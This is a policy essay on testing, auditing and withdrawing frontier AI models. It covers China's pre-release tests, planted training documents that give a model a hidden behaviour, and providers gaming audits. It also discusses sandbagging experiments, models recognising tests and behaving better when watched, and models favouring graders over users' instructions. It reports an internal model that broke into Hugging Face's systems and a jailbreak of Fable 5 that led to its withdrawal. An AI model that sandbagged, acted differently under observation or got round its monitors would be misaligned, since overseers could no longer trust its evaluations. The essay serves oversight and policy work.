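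Malicious users look for a prompt that works and share it, rather than drawing prompts at random, and from then on the average failure rate has little to do with the harm. Bit Wise points out that the standard tests models with plain questions and answers and includes no red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get past a model's safeguards). A model could pass and still comply when a user approaches a prohibited subject indirectly. According to Bit Wise, commercial Chinese models resist the simplest attempts, and services often close a chat after a refusal. Bengio and colleagues add that testing before release has become less reliable as models have become better at recognizing when they are being tested.

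### When the developer knows the questions

Under the Chinese standard, the developer writes the test questions and so knows them in advance. The standard also suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a reasonable way to train a model, but those questions are then no longer good evidence of how it handles new ones. In the extreme case, a program that had memorised 2,000 questions with an approved reaction to each would get a perfect score even if it could not respond acceptably to any other question. Real models do apply some of what they learn to new questions, but measuring how much requires questions the model was not trained on.

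Monthly updates to the test help only if the developer records the model's score on the new questions before training on them. Specialised agencies also prepare models for the test, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025).

Repeated attempts inflate the result further. A model with a true failure rate of 12% has only about a 3% chance of passing a 1,000-question test with a 90% pass mark. If its developer could submit the unchanged model ten times, with new random questions each time, the chance of at least one pass would rise to about a quarter. Chinese companies change their models between rounds, and many of the changes are presumably real improvements, but the regulator should still consider the earlier attempts when it interprets the last score.

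On the scale of holds, weakened and fails, a fixed test is "weakened" as a measure of average behaviour on familiar subjects, because the number of possible inputs is enormous. It "fails" as proof that a catastrophic answer is rarer than one in a million, because paying for more trials doesn't make them resemble what users will try next year.

### A few bad documents among millions

Inspecting training data has a similar problem. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a hidden behaviour, in this case the harmless one of producing gibberish when it met a particular cue. About the same number sufficed for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. An attacker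 therefore didn't need to control a fixed share of the data, which would have made large models much harder to corrupt. The experiment doesn't show whether the number stays the same for much larger models or more complicated behaviours.

Suppose that a dataset of 100 million documents contains 250 planted ones, and that inspectors read 4,000 at random. The number of planted documents they can expect to see is

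4,000 × 250 / 100,000,000 = 0.01

so they have about a 1% chance of seeing even one. For a 95% chance they would have to read about 1.2 million documents, and they would also have to recognise a planted document when they saw it. Under the Chinese standard a single discovery wouldn't fail the dataset anyway, since 160 unacceptable items out of 4,000 are allowed. The software check on a tenth of the data would probably scan about 25 of the 250. But it looks for illegal and harmful content, which a planted document need not contain.

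The standard does require developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, its term for hidden behaviours of this kind, and to repair any they find. The assessor checks that the developer has a method and records of using it. The assessment does not measure whether the method can find a deliberately planted backdoor.

The sampling assumption fails for a handful of planted items, but reading 4,000 items is still a good way to measure a dataset's general quality. If 4% of the items are unacceptable, a sample of that size will usually estimate that share to within about 0.6 percentage points. Both conclusions assume the developer is honest. Bit Wise notes that a company could train on non-compliant data and hide it from the regulator, and inspecting the finished weights would not expose it.

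### What the regime achieves

China's regulator can use a model before the public does and can keep it offline, which neither the AI Office nor any California agency can do routinely. It also knows who runs each service. Apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use.

Much of the protection comes from duties that continue after the test. Under the standard, companies must monitor what users type, employ staff to watch the quality of answers and update their keyword lists at least weekly. The Interim Measures require them to stop illegal output when they discover it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Companies can therefore catch failures that the test missed. The regulator also enforces these rules. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, it dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese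 law firm Merits and Tree.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that mandatory assessment, monitoring and rapid response could be a foundation for handling more severe threats from AI. This seems right about the institutions, because officials who already have test accounts and a contact at every developer could ask about hacking as easily as about politics. But the pass marks would not carry over, for the reasons above.

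Updates are a weak point because the Chinese registry mostly tracks model families. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* finds that new versions are generally invisible in the registry. It gives the example of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share one entry despite their different training. The standard calls for developers to repeat their in-house assessment after "important" updates but doesn't define "important".

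### Downloaded weights

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and a file of weights is not a service. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July. It describes Beijing as tolerating and even encouraging such releases. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on those weights still has to go through the regulator, but someone who runs them privately or offers them to customers abroad does not. The original service's keyword filters and monitoring staff do not come with the download.

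A licence can cover a model that runs on millions of private devices, as long as the manufacturer controls the software around it. The CAC's notice includes three services that run on the phone itself among the 133 new filings of September and October 2026. The standard requires such services to start through an official channel, screen answers on the device and receive security updates whenever the phone is online. Copying makes the licence fail when anyone can download the weights and run them with other software.

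### Harm before release

Permission to release comes too late if a model does harm while its developer is still testing it. Stan reported that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026 were still in internal testing. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), a research model that the company used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

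China's filing rule would not have applied to these models either, because Article 2 exempts development that doesn't serve the public. Constantin reports that California's disclosure rules didn't cover the incident. OpenAI wants SB 53 extended to frontier models in training or evaluation. Andrš argues that the EU's AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases. A government that wanted a licence to prevent such incidents would have to require it before a developer lets a new model act on its own with access to real systems. The first tests would then need strict isolation, and officials might be judging a model still in training.

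### Estimating rare failures and keeping questions secret

Importance sampling is one way to estimate the rate of rare failures with fewer trials. Testers deliberately ask more of the risky questions, then correct for how seldom those questions occur in real use. If one prompt in 10,000 concerns pathogens and dangerous answers come only from those prompts, 300 clean trials on pathogen prompts can put the failure rate there below 1%, and the rate across all prompts below one in a million. Testers would need three million clean trials to reach the same overall bound by sampling prompts as they occur in real use. The method depends on knowing which prompts are dangerous and how common they are. The one-in-a-million bound also doesn't apply to a malicious user who asks only about pathogens, for whom the bound is 1%.

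*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested two methods on small language models: importance sampling and a method based on a model's internal activity. Both beat ordinary random sampling, and importance sampling did best. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how likely each prompt in a sample was to produce a harmful answer. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the sample grew, and the researchers used this trend to forecast failures at up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The forecasts assume that future prompts will come from the same population, so an attacker with a new idea can make them wrong.

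A regulator could rely on such a method once it had worked repeatedly on real services. Before each launch, researchers would run perhaps 100,000 trials and publish a forecast of the first month's failure rate. Independent auditors would then examine a sample of real traffic, weighted towards risky prompts. If the forecasts were within a factor of three of the observed rate for, say, nine launches out of ten, a licence could set a numerical limit on rare failures instead of a pass mark on a list of questions. Backdoor inspections need a separate blind trial, in which one team plants a behaviour in some of a group of models and another team has to identify which.

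None of this works unless the test questions stay secret, and storing them securely is not enough. When officials test a hosted model through an account, their questions reach the developer's servers, where the company can record them. The safest rule is therefore to use each question only once. At 3,000 questions per service, the 133 filings of September and October 2026 would have used about 400,000, more than officials can write by hand. They could generate questions by computer, but those would tend to resemble one another and so provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions. The regulator could reuse questions if it ran the model on machines it controls, but the developer would then have to trust it with the model's weights.

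Regulators can check whether the secrecy is working by giving the same model old questions and new ones of equal difficulty. A model that does much better on the old questions has probably learned the test. If the gap stayed below one percentage point for a year across all the large developers, that would be good evidence that the hidden set was still measuring behaviour.

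## Independent audits of frontier models

Chinese officials test chatbots themselves before the public can use them. California is trying to build a profession of outside auditors, but its laws don't yet require any developer to hire one. The deepest audits of 2026 therefore took place under agreements that developers entered voluntarily and could limit.

### Audit laws and embedded assessors

California has two laws on AI audits, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-credentialed auditors called independent verification organizations. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. That gives developers a reason to buy an audit but also to look for a lenient auditor, so a lot depends on the criteria for credentials, which are due by 1 May 2027.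 AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to register and meet standards for independence and reporting, starting in 2029.

In an executive order of 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom told state agencies to speed up both laws. He also gave them until 16 November to recommend policies on compulsory verification and on auditors who work inside the companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already let in some independent evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has. They also have company hardware and desks, and Anthropic can't veto the risk analyses they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety-relevant information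 would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators see it on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions. The company also wants evaluators to own no equity in it and not depend on it financially.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors. Their tasks are narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well in ways the task-setter didn't intend). Apollo has six people there for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they are studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice from the models' reasoning.

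By 4 December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Apollo might now be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Apollo had negotiated the right to explain such limits in public. Without that right, readers of its eventual findings could easily have mistaken an inconclusive result for a reassuring one. Before the complaint, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the pilot fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

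Still, auditors usually get far less than this. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days of access through an online interface. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

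The fullest test of embedded auditing so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's methods. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free in the analysis.

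Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks that people can specify clearly. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

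METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

Access to internal data changed the result in at least two places. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the scores of unreleased models rule out a single jump by Anthropic in spring followed by progress at the old rate, a reading that the public models alone would have allowed. METR also read the private version of Anthropic's risk report. The public version, in August, had put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too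 low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

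Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had no veto over the conclusions, but it could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks matter most for anyone deciding what to do next, since they determine whether a doubled pace will fade or keep growing. The 80% figure is a judgment based partly on evidence that readers can't see.

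The assessment had other gaps. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of them. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

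Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, because an auditor worried about the speed of AI progress shouldn't want to publish details that could increase it. But the company also benefits commercially from the secrecy, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to any one deletion. Confidentiality can also be short-lived. In October Anthropic cited compute as an example of information too sensitive to share, and on 4 December Kaplan published the general level of compute behind most of the year's Claude models.

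METR's earlier work lost much less to redaction. Sato, a METR researcher, wrote that redactions had not affected the conclusions of its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. The redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, were also mostly unimportant. Deeper access seems to lead auditors to evidence that companies are less willing to publish.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra writes that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Published evidence would let outside scientists help develop standards and judge the evaluators. Safety auditors do not yet have a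 standard to apply, so they cannot simply report that a company meets it, as a financial auditor can with a company's accounts.

Where the evidence really has to stay secret, a second team could also examine it. A court or regulator would have good grounds for trusting redacted audits if two teams, each with the full evidence and no contact with the other, reached compatible estimates in nearly every case. Nobody has published such a comparison yet.

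### When testers draw out too little

Weak elicitation can make a capable model look safe, and it can greatly understate a model's ability even on ordinary tasks. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that R1-Zero, a precursor of R1, solved 71.0% of the problems in an American mathematics competition when it gave one answer to each. The same weights scored 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. An auditor with ten days of access may also set token limits too low to see what an agent can do, the problem AISI found in its experiments.

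A developer's own engineers are usually best at getting a model to perform well, which helps explain why METR relied heavily on Anthropic's scores for Mythos 5.1. The auditor therefore has to choose between its own tests, which usually draw out less of the model's ability, and figures from the company it is auditing. Putting evaluators inside the company eases this problem if they can use the same tools as the engineers, but the November assessment involved no hands-on testing of unreleased models.

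Models might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), AISI and collaborators had one team train five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and asked another team to identify them. The second team couldn't do so reliably. Further training consistently brought out the hidden abilities, even with a single correct demonstration of the task, but better prompts didn't do so reliably. Training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been.

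A short fine-tune is the most promising basis for an elicitation standard, but it requires more than query access to the model. The standard would also have to set a minimum budget, a set of tools and the number of attempts. To test whether it was strict enough, a regulator could have another team re-examine each model a year later with ten times the budget and newer tools. If the second team rarely found more than the audit had allowed for, legislators could attach consequences to a clean result, with a safety margin based on the gaps between the two teams' results. Until then, an audit "fails" as a certificate that a model lacks a skill, and is "weakened" as an estimate of what users can do with the model today.

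### Models that recognise the test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

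Models also sometimes mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safety document published with the model) reports that the model did this in about 13% of conversations in automated behaviour tests. Rates like this probably understate the problem, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The more important question is whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in 2025 that special training had reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% across a set of tests. But the models often reasoned about whether they were being tested, and OpenAI and Apollo found that this awareness made them behave better. An unknown part of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use. Apollo also cites joint work showing that, as reinforcement learning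 continues, models can increasingly favour what seems likely to satisfy a grader over what users tell them to do.

One way to make tests harder for a model to recognise is to draw them from real use. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method in which a new model continues anonymised conversations that real users had with earlier models. The models said they were being tested much less often than they did in invented scenarios. The method suits chat better than long agentic tasks, where testers have to simulate the websites, files and colleagues that the agent deals with, and any mistake in the simulation can reveal the test. It also provides few examples of rare, dangerous situations, and none of situations that no user has yet brought about.

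Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, offers another check. Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns in Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test and suppressed them. Misbehaviour rose moderately, to about the level of earlier models or lower. This result is useful because it roughly measures how much the model's good behaviour depended on knowing it was being tested. But nobody can be sure that the researchers suppressed every pattern that mattered.

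Auditing games give a better idea of how far to trust such methods, because the organisers know the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This result is a strong argument for giving auditors deeper access. The sandbagging game was less encouraging. Simple detectors that read a model's internal activity showed promise, but the team that built the models could mislead them.

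Both games used planted behaviours, and behaviours that arise by accident in training may look different inside the model. For now, interpretability can support an audit or give a reason to look further, but it can't show by itself that a model has no hidden behaviours. Before the law could rely on it, auditors would need to catch nearly all the hidden behaviours in blind trials on dozens of models, and rarely report one in a model that has none. They would also need tests that models can barely distinguish from real use, with a score close to 0.5 on Needham and colleagues' measure.

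### Audits that expire

New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether a language model stays the same for that long. Models from five providers played the role of a venture capital fund, deciding whether to invest in a startup, and how much, based on a pitch in which only the founder's name and university changed. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 model calls in total.

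A year after four models were audited in September 2025, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the interface that Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. All the models favoured founders from elite universities in every round, but in the fourth model the advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The size of the advantage also differed in the other models' successors, and in one of them it affected whether the model invested rather than how much.

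The direction of the bias therefore stayed the same for longer than any measurement of its size remained accurate. An employer or fund that relied on the 2025 audit would have been right that the model favoured elite universities, but would have had the wrong figure for the model it was using, and nothing in the model's responses would have revealed the error. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, in documents they could edit at any time. In both cases where the promise could be compared with events, the provider gave less notice than it had promised.

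Facchini proposes three remedies:

- Providers should attach a version record to every response.
- Any change to the model should trigger a new audit, replacing the fixed yearly interval.
- Regulators should audit families of models for biases that the whole family shares.

Audits that expire when a model changes would help only if providers reported every change, including changes to filters and default settings. A full audit after each change would be impractical for a frontier model, so the results of a short repeat test might have to determine when a longer one is due. An independent monitor could run the short test daily for a year on the model offered under its ordinary public name. If the monitor detected no meaningful shift that the provider had failed to announce, an audit with this expiry rule would be fit for legal use.

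Because open-weight models are easy to copy, a firm can run one on its own servers and decide when to replace the file, so the model can't change without the firm's knowledge. An audit of that copy "holds" against this problem as long as the firm leaves the file and settings alone. An audit of a hosted model is "weakened", and a deceptive provider could show one model to the auditor and another to customers. The technical proposals below cover methods for proving that the two are identical.

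### Choosing the model that passes

A developer can also mislead an auditor while presenting the model it actually uses. Models with the same overall accuracy can make different predictions about particular people. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer exploits this, either by training many plausible models and keeping the most convenient one or by editing a finished model directly.

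If a model is flexible enough, which roughly means it has at least as many adjustable numbers as people to score, its owner can provably change any one person's result to any value without changing the other scored results, except those of people the model treats as identical. In tests on four standard datasets about credit, income and reoffending, this method could, with one exception, reverse the decision about any chosen person while keeping overall accuracy within 1% of the original. Pushing a prediction as far as 90% or 10% was harder, and was possible for 99.9% of people in the two largest datasets but only 30% in the smallest, which covered 1,000 loan applicants. In a separate case about California wildfires, both approaches could reverse a model's estimate of the effect of climate change.

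An auditor who sees the documentation and can query the model will miss both kinds of manipulation. Access to the training data and code exposes an edited model, because rerunning the code produces a different one. It doesn't expose selection, because the disclosed code does produce the chosen model. Chou and colleagues conclude that an auditor can catch selection only if the developer registers its plan for the search before starting it. Requiring good results on several measures limits manipulation but doesn't eliminate it.

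These were small prediction models like those banks use, and the proof doesn't show that anyone can make a frontier language model pass any safety test. Selection could still affect frontier audits. A laboratory saves many versions of a model late in training, and several may do about equally well on general benchmarks. If the laboratory releases the version that scores best on the auditor's tests, that score will tend to be too high, even if nobody meant to cheat.

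A dishonest provider might give false answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few false answers could mislead an audit of fairness between two groups. With 400 queries split equally between the groups, two changed answers can hide a disparity of one percentage point. An auditor who already knew the true answers to 20 of the queries would have only about a one in ten chance of catching either change. The paper also cites a 2025 Reuters investigation, which found that Meta had tracked which search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran those searches itself and deleted the results.

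Their remedy is to make the provider answer many more queries without knowing which ones will count. They proved that a cheating provider would then have to falsify many more answers, and their experiments suggest that the method requires little extra computation. It needs a simple numerical measure, so it suits loan decisions better than open-ended questions about dangerous skills. It also doesn't address providers that answer honestly but have carefully selected the model for the audit. Registering the search plan is a long-standing practice in clinical trials but still only a proposal for frontier models. In a convincing test, some developers would secretly select for the audit while others didn't, and auditors would use the registered plans to try to tell them apart.

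### Auditing the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the last version before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model and how staff respond to alarms.

Audits of procedures have found specific faults. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It objected especially to an internal survey on how staff used the models, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI replied that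 it had patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

The peculiarities of machine learning affect this kind of audit less. An auditor can read the access logs, see who approved a release and check whether an alarm reached a person, much as in a bank or a chemical plant. A monitor can still miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for, and a company can limit the auditor to the systems it chooses to show. A legal right of access that doesn't depend on a contract with the company would solve the second problem, but the first has no simple legal solution. OpenAI's assessors have no such right, as Apollo found within three weeks.

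The best test of a monitoring system is to stage prohibited actions without warning the people who run it and count how many they catch. If independent teams did this several times a year and got consistent catch rates, a court could reasonably rely on an auditor's statement that the monitors covered a given share of internal activity and caught a given share of staged violations. The court would have much less reason to rely on the same auditor's opinion that the model is safe.

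## The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Audits can reveal that a model is dangerous, but to act on that finding, a government needs a way to withdraw the model from its users. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off every customer's access to them within five hours. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

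### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and stop the model from answering when a request looks dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

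By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a narrower way past the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 pm on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning asking Anthropic to withdraw the latest model. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by about 10 pm.

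Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, abroad or in the United States, could use either model, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that he had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic shut out everyone because it couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

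### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government gave several reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Another official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, a reason that would apply to any model this good at hacking.

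Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls before Fable's launch. It is therefore hard to know how much the jailbreak contributed to the order.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws. In Amazon's report, Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also suspected that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, the whole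 industry would have to stop releasing new ones.

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but some outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion. More than 80 security executives and experts asked for the restrictions to be lifted.

The government's case is stronger if the jailbreak is treated as a sign that worse ones were possible, rather than as the danger itself. Amazon had its result within about two days of the launch, and a foreign intelligence service could spend months looking for something worse. Anthropic answers that it set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so a jailbreak can get into this "safety margin" without reaching the abilities that only Mythos has. Both arguments are reasonable, and the public evidence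 doesn't settle how far a skilled attacker could have extended the bypass.

A rule that withdraws any model with a known jailbreak fails because of elicitation. With enough effort, people can probably get every current model to do something forbidden, so finding a jailbreak doesn't distinguish the dangerous models from the rest. Testing before release doesn't solve this, since the US government had tested Fable's safeguards.

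### The return

Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter allowing organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. One person familiar with the June order had already called it "a de-facto licensing regime".

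On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Fable came back on 1 July with an additional classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect the repeated attempts. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

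When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model and one of those that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The fix therefore makes sense if officials were worried about what else Fable might do after a similar bypass, but less so if they thought the behaviour in the report was dangerous in itself.

### Why a narrow order became a total one

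Withdrawal works for a hosted model such as Fable because its developer has no copies to trace, but the same order would not have affected weights that people had already downloaded. Even when a hosted model is withdrawn, users still know about any vulnerabilities they have found with it, and people who repair software lose a tool.

Restricting a model by nationality is much harder. An internet address shows roughly where a computer is, but not its owner's citizenship. Even a passport isn't always enough, because the export rules treat a foreign citizen with permanent residence in the United States differently from one on a temporary visa. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that many requests come from a company's internal software or an autonomous agent rather than from a person logging in. Either may be working for employees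 of several nationalities, and the provider may see only the company's account.

None of this is specific to machine learning. A provider with enough time could check documents as banks do, although a foreign user could still borrow an American's account, so restriction by nationality counts as "weakened" rather than a failure. But Lutnick's letter took effect immediately, which left no time to build such checks. The order of 26 June was workable because it named organisations, whose accounts Anthropic could identify, and dropped the nationality test for their employees.

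### Three legal tests

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The Commerce Department can send one without holding a hearing or consulting the public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often sends such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

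The government does have to show that there was an export, which is doubtful for a hosted model. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who prompts Fable gets an answer and never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The essay finds this argument weak, because the regulations don't count releasing a compiled program as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from one.

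Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the legal basis is at least plausible, since some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they helped someone build hacking tools. Weights are the clearest fit for export law, but a control on them wouldn't affect ordinary users of a hosted model.

Whether access counts as an export has little to do with how dangerous the model is. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick on 18 June what evidence and criteria the Commerce Department had used, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard.

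Article 93 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to the real issue, because the European Commission can base an order on a risk that an evaluation has substantiated. An order would also cover the EU market rather than people of a particular nationality, so a provider could comply fairly well by checking users' locations and billing addresses. But the article doesn't specify how serious a jailbreak has to be, so the Commission and a provider could disagree about Amazon's report, as Anthropic and the White House did.

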